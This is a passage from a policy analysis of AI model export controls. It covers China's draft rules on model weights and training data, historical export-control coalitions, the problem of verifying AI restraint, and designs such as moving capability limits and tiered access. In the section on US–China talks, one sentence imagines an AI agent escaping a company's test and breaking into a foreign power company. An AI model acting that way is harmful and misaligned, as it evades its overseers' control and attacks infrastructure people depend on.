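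A model's training data can also bring it under the controls. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", which the country's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times describes the size and ranking thresholds as applying to models trained on important data, which would make the control much narrower. But two law firms, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin (in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026), treat the data and the thresholds as separate triggers. Their reading is probably right, since 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the data rule applies to models of any size.

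On that reading, a small model trained on restricted hospital records could need a licence, and so could a 3-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages. The data rule exempts models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total, provided the developer takes security measures and the model does not reproduce the data. A second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources.

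### What companies could still sell

Access to a restricted model through an API, a website or an app would need no licence, and neither would a lightweight version that runs on a customer's device. Delivering the weights to a foreign customer would need one. Putting the model on a Chinese company's own servers abroad also counts as an export, but the ministry says it could qualify for an automatic licence. China would control the transfer of weights but not the kind of access that Washington cut off in June.

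Developers who publish their weights would also face few obstacles. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so in most cases a company could go ahead as soon as it files. The controls do not cover technology that is already public. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the promised process would mean in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes his warning that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

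One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies before making them, and must also register exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration also applies when a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal. Under the draft, a similar purchase would need an export licence, which would make it harder for developers to escape a Chinese restriction by relocating.

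Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use overseas, according to the CCTV-linked account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed registering some recent and forthcoming models. The licensing system does not exist yet, so neither case tests it, and a government that wants to calm an industry tends to publicise its quickest approvals.

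The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the additions as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Companies must keep registering until the final catalogue takes effect.

### Misuse, bargaining power or a lead?

The ministry's stated reason is that non-state actors or malicious groups could use AI-generated attack software against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Reuters had already reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models,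 including unreleased ones.

The ban on malicious-code tools fits this explanation well, but the rest of the draft fits it badly. The draft does not cover published models, however dangerous they are, so GLM-5.3 would stay available despite its browser attacks. It also uses a test based on how many people use a model, which has little to do with danger. The same announcement would control the manufacture of solar cells. The ministry justifies this by pointing to solar technology's use in space and defence, but China also dominates the industry.

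Another explanation is bargaining power. China has pressured other countries through its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and those countries are now looking for other suppliers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Ministry has therefore been searching for new sources of leverage. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 makes the same point approvingly, arguing that the United States restricts chips and design software, and China can now respond by restricting technologies in which it leads. A popular model is useful here because a threat to withhold the next version works only on customers who depend on the model. China acted similarly in 2020, when it added algorithms to the list after President Trump threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

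The draft would also protect what Chinese developers know. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies. China's models trail America's, but its developers are unusually good at training strong models with few chips. Publishing the weights does not reveal the training code or data behind that efficiency. The draft would cover training methods separately, which suggests that the government wants to keep them from competitors.

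Many governments would welcome all of these benefits, and the near-automatic licences suggest that Beijing has not decided how far to pursue any of them. It can approve every release this year and start refusing them next year without writing a new rule. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reached a similar view two months before the draft appeared. He noted that President Xi Jinping had called for open source and openness as well as security and controllability in a July speech, and concluded that the government had not yet settled the balance.

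Chinese departments began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, so they had probably started before the Fable 5 order of 12 June and were not simply replying to it. They did borrow an American threshold, and the ministry says it drew on international practice. At most, the timing suggests that American controls gave Beijing a model to adapt and an excuse to do so.

### If the best Chinese weights stopped appearing

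If Beijing did begin refusing licences for new weights, anyone who had downloaded an older Chinese model could keep using it, and businesses that only need a model's outputs could buy them through an API. But those businesses would then depend on a foreign supplier whose government could cut off their access, which is the risk that led some of them to consider Chinese models. Projects such as Singapore's national model, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to keep building on an ageing version or find another base.

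If Chinese developers stopped releasing new model weights, the effect on an American restriction would depend on the restriction's target. A criminal group that wants a model nobody can monitor needs the weights, so it would have to wait longer for a substitute. In the break-even example, a four-month lag gave a restriction a value of 6. If the lag doubled to eight months and the government lifted the restriction when the substitute arrived, the value would rise to 80 − 32 − 18 = 30. But the longer lag would not keep the capability from China's intelligence services, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick named among his reasons for the June order.

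Other developers would also have a gap in the market to fill. In March, Nvidia, which profits when more people run their own models, announced a coalition to build open models with partners including France's Mistral and India's Sarvam. Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of winning foreign users, since publishing weights has earned them trust and adoption, though at the expense of revenue. ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, so the proposal may have increased the supply of Chinese weights in the short run.

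A rival that restricts its models for its own reasons can stop when those reasons change. A control that other suppliers agree to apply is firmer, and the United States has tried several times to get one.

### Nuclear suppliers after 1974

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive containing plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Meanwhile, France and West Germany were negotiating to sell other countries reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. If the United States had tightened only its own export rules, buyers could have turned to France or West Germany.

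Seven nuclear suppliers began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The group had 15 members by the time it published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to sell listed nuclear items only if the buyer promised not to make explosives with them and let international inspectors check how they were used. Members also agreed to restrain sales of reprocessing and enrichment plants, but did not ban them.

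The United States used persuasion with the other suppliers and more direct pressure on their customers. It warned South Korea that buying a French reprocessing plant would endanger American support, and Seoul gave up the purchase in 1976. It offered Pakistan combat aircraft to give up its own French plant, and later cut off aid. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978. West Germany refused to abandon its sale to Brazil.

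All the suppliers, including the two rival superpowers, thought that more nuclear-armed states would be dangerous, but they disagreed about which sales were risky. From 1978 American law required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The group as a whole adopted that condition only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Pakistan got round the suppliers by using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Still, the group has lasted for half a century and now has 48 members, including China.

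### The pipeline that Europe wanted

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. European manufacturers could still supply it, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence.

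Companies in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy held contracts for the turbines and compressors. General Electric had designed the rotors used in many of the turbines, but the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them. The United States therefore needed four allied governments to cooperate, and France alone could supply the key part.

Washington offered little to make up for the lost contracts beyond talk of alternative energy supplies. It threatened to bar companies that delivered the equipment from buying American goods and technology. The British government prohibited several companies from obeying the American order, and the French government ordered its own to fulfil their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest European ally, opposed him. Companies shipped the equipment, and the United States imposed its penalties. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13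 November, less than five months after extending them.

The European allies did not share Washington's fears about the pipeline. American officials believed that it would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. European governments expected it to bring jobs during a recession and energy from outside the Middle East. They also saw that the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union, which made the sacrifice asked of Europe look one-sided. Reagan announced that the allies had agreed to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being part of any such agreement. Gas began to flow through the pipeline in 1984.

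### Chipmaking machines in 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers expected to lose sales, and Lam Research forecast a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue for 2023. They also complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling to China. Within a year Japan and the Netherlands had adopted similar controls, which took effect in July and September 2023 respectively.

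Few suppliers had to agree. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan make nearly all the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML makes the kind used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government had refused to license its export to China since 2019, after American lobbying. American and Japanese companies make most of the other essential tools.

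The United States could also credibly threaten to restrict the equipment itself. Its export rules can apply to foreign products that contain American technology or are made with it, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in California. The Dutch and Japanese governments kept some say over the details by agreeing to their own controls. Neither has published a list of American concessions, so it is hard to know what else Washington offered.

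Japan and the Netherlands shared some of the American concern about China's military. Japan had the more immediate reason because China is its neighbour. The Dutch were more reluctant. Their trade minister said in 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one, and the resulting rules did not name China. The agreement also cost ASML less than a full embargo would have, because Chinese chipmakers could still legally buy older machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024.

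After the United States persuaded two allies to copy its restriction, China responded by copying the method. From August 2023, it required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

Shared fear of a danger helps explain these results, as does the small number of governments involved. Reagan needed only four allied governments to cooperate on the pipeline, but they did not share his fear. He could threaten their companies, as the United States could threaten ASML forty years later, but the European governments were willing to order those companies to defy him. For frontier AI models, the two countries that matter most are the United States and China, and an American government cannot pressure China as it pressured the Netherlands. The nuclear suppliers are a more hopeful comparison, since both superpowers took part. Both worried about what third parties might do,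 much as the Chinese ministry worries about non-state actors with tools for writing malicious code.

### Talks with Beijing and calls for pacing

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The US government announced both on 25 September after a summit between Trump and Xi, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries had earlier agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

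An incident channel can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power company, a quick call may prevent retaliation. But the channel does not limit what either country builds, and it works only if the caller tells the truth. China published its draft controls three weeks after the summit, and in November the United States introduced its rule on chips rented to Chinese companies.

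Two weeks before the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). At the end of September, six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors can report what a company is doing but don't slow it down. That week Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

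Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. By the 2026 measurements, that lead is roughly four to seven months, so the total delay could be no longer than that. He therefore wanted to make the lead as large as possible, which gives his company a safety argument for restricting its Chinese competitors.

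Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody had a clear answer, and talk of China catching up continued even though tests kept showing Chinese models behind. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Widening the American lead to make Americans comfortable with restraint may also give China a reason to refuse restraint, because in Beijing such efforts look like an attempt to hold China back. The CCTV-linked account contrasts the Chinese draft with what it describes as Amodei's plan for a circle of democracies that would isolate their rivals.

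### What each side could check

If each government could see what the other was doing, neither would need to trust the other's intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two states that both hold back get 3 each, and one that secretly breaks the agreement gets 4. Suppose the other state detects the cheating with probability d and responds at once by abandoning the agreement too, so that each gets 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from holding back if d is above one third, so inspectors can make an agreement hold without catching every violation.

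Inspections have to detect cheating quickly. If a state that cheats gains half the benefit before the other responds, it gets 2.5 instead of 1 when caught, and the chance of detection must exceed two thirds to deter it. In an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, inspection only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back. Without that reassurance, even honest restraint may achieve nothing, as when Soviet weapons scientists refused to believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons.

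How much a government can verify depends on what the agreement restricts. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, and a foreign customer can test whether an API accepts a given request. An agreement not to publish the weights of models with a particular dangerous ability would therefore be fairly easy to monitor, though nobody could undo a breach.

Training is harder to verify. At the speed assumed earlier for a well-run H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months. A data centre of that size uses tens of megawatts, so it is difficult to hide. But the largest Chinese runs so far, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would need only about 6,400 chips for the same period, and those could sit in a building that also serves ordinary customers. Even if inspectors found the chips, they would not know what the chips were calculating.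 American inspectors had the same problem with exported supercomputers. A data centre can switch from serving a chatbot to training its successor without any visible change, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container.

A finished model that stays inside the company is even harder to check. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights, and the CCTV-linked account argues that open weights let researchers everywhere check a model's safety for far less than it cost to train. If Beijing stopped publication, American testers would have to rely on an API whose owner could see their questions and alter the answers. Even if every released model were completely open, testers would learn nothing about the unreleased ones, which a pause in development would also have to cover. To check those, each country would have to let evaluators trusted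 by the other into its leading laboratories, where they would also see the training methods that China's draft is meant to keep in the country.

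## How can a restriction be designed to hold under competition?

A government that cannot persuade its rivals to hold back can still design its own rule to account for their progress. It can promise to lift the restriction once foreigners sell a substitute, raise the limit as foreign products improve, give selected users access before everyone else, or set an end date. The United States has tried versions of all four. The longest-running example is its control on satellite images, which has allowed for foreign competition since the 1990s.

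### A legal test for foreign substitutes

The US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, says that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. Another section of the act, in the US Code's *Export Control Reform*, requires the Commerce Department to set up a process for assessing foreign availability. The department must assess whether foreign items are comparable in quality and plentiful enough to make the American control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", but the act does not say whether that means lifting the control or persuading the foreign supplier to adopt one.

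The detailed procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A company can ask BIS at any time to remove a national security control, or can challenge a refused licence within 90 days. It submits evidence such as catalogues, sales receipts or test results, and BIS checks four criteria:

- The country in question can actually get the item.
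- The item comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable, including in whatever attribute led the government to control it.

The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide. If the item meets all four criteria, the national security control ends unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more while American diplomats try to end the foreign supply. If they fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement. A control can therefore last about 22 months after BIS accepts a request, even when the company's claim was correct from the start. At the lags measured in 2026, foreign developers could match several generations of AI models in that time.

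An open-weight Chinese model would easily meet the first two criteria, and probably the third, since anyone can copy it. The dispute would be about its quality. Anthropic's defence in June 2026 would have failed on the second criterion because GPT-5.5, its main example of an equally capable model, was American. Part 768 covers only substitutes from foreign suppliers, so it doesn't help a company that the government has singled out from its domestic competitors.

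The procedure shows signs of long neglect. As of June 2026, its text still relies on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the law firm Akin Gump (2018) described as defunct for most of the previous two decades. It routes proposals to CoCom, the allied committee that closed in 1994, and lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members, alongside Russia and China as countries that should be denied technology. The list of items that qualify for faster licensing is empty.

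Regulators seem to rarely lift a control because they find that foreign companies make comparable products. BIS did so in February 2015 for certain plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, after an industry association showed that a Chinese company made comparable ones. By the end of 2024, the United States was again controlling some advanced etching machines. Exporters of computers and encryption got controls loosened by lobbying Congress and the White House rather than through such a finding.

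When President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, he also ordered that the foreign-availability provisions should not apply to it. According to a note in the US Code, the Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to issue a licence because of them. The government had exempted a technology that might well have passed the foreign-availability test. If officials can make such exemptions, the test constrains them mainly when they do not feel strongly about keeping the control.

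### Satellite images of Israel

The 1996 Kyl–Bingaman Amendment lets the US government license American companies to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those already available commercially (quoted in Brothers, 2020, *Satellite Imagery with Respect to Israel*). The limit can therefore change with foreign competition without a new law. The analyst Matt Korda pointed out that even the United States does not have such protection (Michigan Public, 2023).

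The Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sets the limit. From 1998 the limit was 2 metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square two metres wide. In July 2020, NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* lowered it to 0.4 metres because foreign images that sharp were "readily and consistently available". This increased the number of pixels covering a car from about two to about 50.

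NOAA checked the sellers' claims by analysing sample images and found that they were as sharp as advertised. It did not count the very few foreign companies that offered, or would soon offer, even finer images, because customers could not yet get these readily and consistently. Under this standard, the limit moves only after customers can reliably get a substitute.

French Pléiades satellites had been selling images of Israel's region at about half a metre since 2012, yet a formal review in 2018 left the 2-metre limit in place. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a memo from a Palestinian policy network, calls that review circular, saying that NOAA staff apparently tried to buy detailed images and failed because, as Americans, they were blocked by the rule they were reviewing. This may not be the whole explanation, because the rule binds licensed satellite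 operators, and in 2020 NOAA found resellers inside the United States offering sharper foreign images.

The change followed a campaign by two archaeologists who needed the images for their research, according to an account by one of them, *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020). The amendment allows the limit to change, but only if someone produces the evidence and gets an official to look at it. The restriction itself has stayed in force for thirty years, perhaps because loosening it never required Congress to vote against protecting Israel.

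### Three tiers of satellite

In May 2020 NOAA applied the same thinking to all private American imaging satellites. Its *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) reports roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006, and says that more than 250 had since begun operating or were being planned. American licences barred radar satellites from producing images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres.

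NOAA first proposed sorting satellites by how much danger they posed. Companies objected that nearly all of them would fall into the high-risk category. The final rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), sorts them by who else sells "substantially the same" data, which it defines as a market substitute.

| Who else offers the data | Tier | What the licence adds |
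|---|---|---|
| Suppliers outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | 1 | Only basic conditions, including the limit on images of Israel |
| Only US-licensed suppliers | 2 | The company must obey temporary orders to stop collecting or distributing images, and get the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| Nobody | 3 | The tier 2 conditions, plus custom ones for a year at a time and normally three years at most |

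When foreign competitors match a satellite's capabilities, the government moves it to a less strict tier. NOAA reasons that restricting the satellite cannot prevent harm from images that foreigners sell anyway. If nobody sells such images yet, the government can restrict them temporarily while it adapts its own operations. After three years, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State can extend the restriction.

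The custom conditions have an end date because a limit that only follows the competition has a weakness. NOAA observed that if American companies may offer only what foreign companies already offer, they can at best be "tied for first place". In its radar example, an American company allowed to sell at 0.24 metres would only match the competition, and a foreign company could then offer finer resolution and take the customers who wanted the best.

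The Pentagon had wanted more protection. According to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020), an earlier draft would have capped the resolution of radar images at 0.25 metres and banned companies from sending radar data abroad. Under the final rule, the Defense and State Departments can still contest the tier that Commerce assigns. NOAA also publishes foreign benchmarks, such as those in *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023), which give a company some idea of its likely tier before it builds anything.

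### A moving limit for AI

The Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights also moved with the best open-weight model, but it was based on training compute. An AI version of the satellite rule could use a threshold based on a specific dangerous ability instead.

Suppose government testers keep a private set of 100 recently repaired browser flaws, and each model gets the same budget to turn the repairs into working attacks. The best foreign open-weight model succeeds with 21 and an American model with 57, roughly the success rates CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on its own browser tests. American companies may offer the public any model that scores 21 or less. The developer of the stronger model must block ordinary customers' requests for such attacks, but can sell them everything else the model does. When a foreign model reaches 45, the limit rises to 45.

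Blocking only the tested ability follows the satellite rule, which requires officials to consider whether a temporary condition covers only data that nobody else supplies. It would also have avoided the worst feature of the June order, which cut off translation and bookkeeping along with hacking. But this requires a working filter, and a developer cannot always separate attack skills from the ordinary programming skills that customers pay for.

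The limit would depend heavily on how the foreign model is tested. If a cheap model can make seventy attempts for the price of one by an expensive model, the test should allow it seventy. Testers should also give the foreign model good tools and instructions, because a poor set-up would make it look weaker and keep the limit too low. An agency that wants to keep its control has an incentive to use a poor set-up. The American developer has every reason to find the best one, so the testers could let it submit evidence that they can rerun, much as Part 768 lets companies submit theirs.

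A foreign model should raise the limit permanently only if anyone can download it, because a developer could withdraw a model offered only through an API. If API-only models also counted, officials would need a way to lower the limit again. Part 768 lets BIS revisit a finding when foreign availability disappears.

Tests also fall behind the models. If testers ran them once a quarter, the limit would move a month and a half, on average, after a new foreign model appeared. In the break-even example, a useless restriction loses 4 a month, while the whole four-month restriction was worth only 6. Testing each important model when it appears would be faster. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in the month after the model's release.

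A more serious lag occurs when a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has written a test for. A test can also become too easy. If a foreign and an American model both solve 98 of the 100 problems, they count as equal under the rule, although one may be far better at attacks the test does not include. The testers would have to replace the problems regularly, and every replacement would change the limit and start an argument with the companies affected.

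The opposite danger is relaxing the limit too soon. NOAA's reasoning fits a hostile intelligence service, which needs only one good source, better than it fits careless or malicious individuals. A group that could use a foreign model only by renting expensive chips and setting up the software might do more harm with an American model that works in a browser for $20 a month. Each additional easy source of help with making pathogens plausibly adds to the danger.

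A government could wait to raise the limit until two independent foreign models had passed the test, or until one passing model had been available for a set number of weeks. It could ignore foreign availability for the few abilities that could be used to kill very large numbers of people. But officials would be tempted to keep adding to the list of such abilities, as they were with encryption.

### Early access for defenders and allies

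Tiered access lets some users have a restricted model before others, and is meant to give network defenders a stronger tool than attackers have. Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations from the start, and when Commerce partly relaxed its order in June 2026, about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

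A developer can restrict some of a model's abilities and release the rest. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported that month. The developer loses much less business this way than by withholding the whole model, because most customers never ask for the restricted abilities. That makes the restriction easier to keep in place while foreign rivals compete for those customers.

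Each additional organisation with access makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18 percent with 20 organisations and 63 percent with 100. Such a leak is less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can close a compromised account, but an attacker could do a lot in a few weeks of unnoticed use.

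Somebody also has to choose who gets access, and this invites favouritism. A bank with access can repair its systems before a competitor without it, and a government can reward companies that please it. If the developer chooses instead, it may prefer its largest customers. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would help. Even fair criteria could miss important defenders, because volunteers with no security department maintain much of the software that large organisations depend on.

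The June order also excluded allies. Days later, the leaders of the G7, seven of the largest advanced economies, discussed a "trusted partners" mechanism to get around the American block at their summit in Évian, France. Dario Amodei attended a working lunch there and asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The allies did not quickly get what they wanted, as Lutnick's own "trusted partners" were all American even after he withdrew the order.

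Allies who stay outside may build their own models. This threat is weak in the short run, because no ally has a developer as advanced as the American leaders, and a government that wants a substitute this year would do better to download a Chinese model. The threat is more credible over several years, as Europe's work on replacing American satellite parts showed.

Washington could also offer early access to other governments in return for adopting the same restriction on their own developers and protecting the model properly. Early access to the best defensive tools might attract a country with few AI exports to lose. The offer would be worth less each time Washington cut off a partner without warning.

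### A delay with an end date

If a restriction is only a short delay, customers know they will get the model eventually, so they have less reason to sign a long contract with another supplier. Officials can also let the restriction end without admitting that it failed. The Atlantic Council article on the June order proposes that an emergency order against a widely used AI product should expire after thirty days unless the government renews it with new evidence. The government would also have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours.

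With a 30-day limit on the June order, foreign customers would have known from the first evening the government's deadline for producing more evidence, and Lutnick would have had less room to use an open-ended shutdown in negotiations. The limit would not have shortened the order, which lasted 18 days.

Delays tend to grow. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the American satellite company Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of parts of the Middle East by four days, then extended the delay to two weeks and a larger area. It said this was its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In early April, at the US government's request, it began withholding the images indefinitely, and Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) reports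 that it expected to continue until the war ended. It had restored access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). At the end of November, companies were again withholding images of the war at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

The satellite rule sets no fixed time limit on orders to stop distributing images in a crisis. In this case, the government asked Planet to withhold images instead of ordering it to, and Planet could not easily refuse one of its largest customers. In the Space.com article *It probably will start a precedent*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation argued that withholding the images did more to keep the American public from understanding the war than to affect the battlefield. An end date for AI restrictions would do little if the government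 could avoid it by making informal requests, such as the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. To guard against cyberattacks, they have to find the flaws in their software, write fixes and get people to install them, and the last step is slow. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days from when a fix became available to repair half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 percent were still open after a year. At that pace, an 18-day delay ends before most organisations have done anything, while a four-month delay covers well over half of the repairs. AI tools may have sped up repairs since then, but they have also increased the number of flaws to fix.

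A delay helps much more if defenders can use the restricted model in the meantime. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 switched off for all its customers from 12 to 26 June, so the order kept defenders from using it too. For biological dangers, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better and governments could stock protective equipment, but these measures take months or years.

A government could end a delay once enough systems have been repaired, instead of on a set date. The Verizon figures suggest that it should not wait for every system to be safe, because some organisations never seem to install the repair. A condition such as "90 percent of affected machines have the update" is reachable. The delay would still need a final date, or companies would keep losing sales for as long as other people didn't install the update.

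No published study seems to have measured how much safer a delayed AI release has made anyone. Researchers could start with flaws that defenders found through early access to Mythos. For each flaw, they would record when a fix was released, when most users had installed it, and when a downloadable model could first have found and exploited the flaw. The delay did some good wherever most users installed the fix before a downloadable model could do this. To separate the delay's effect from ordinary maintenance, researchers would also need to compare this software with similar software whose developers had no early access.
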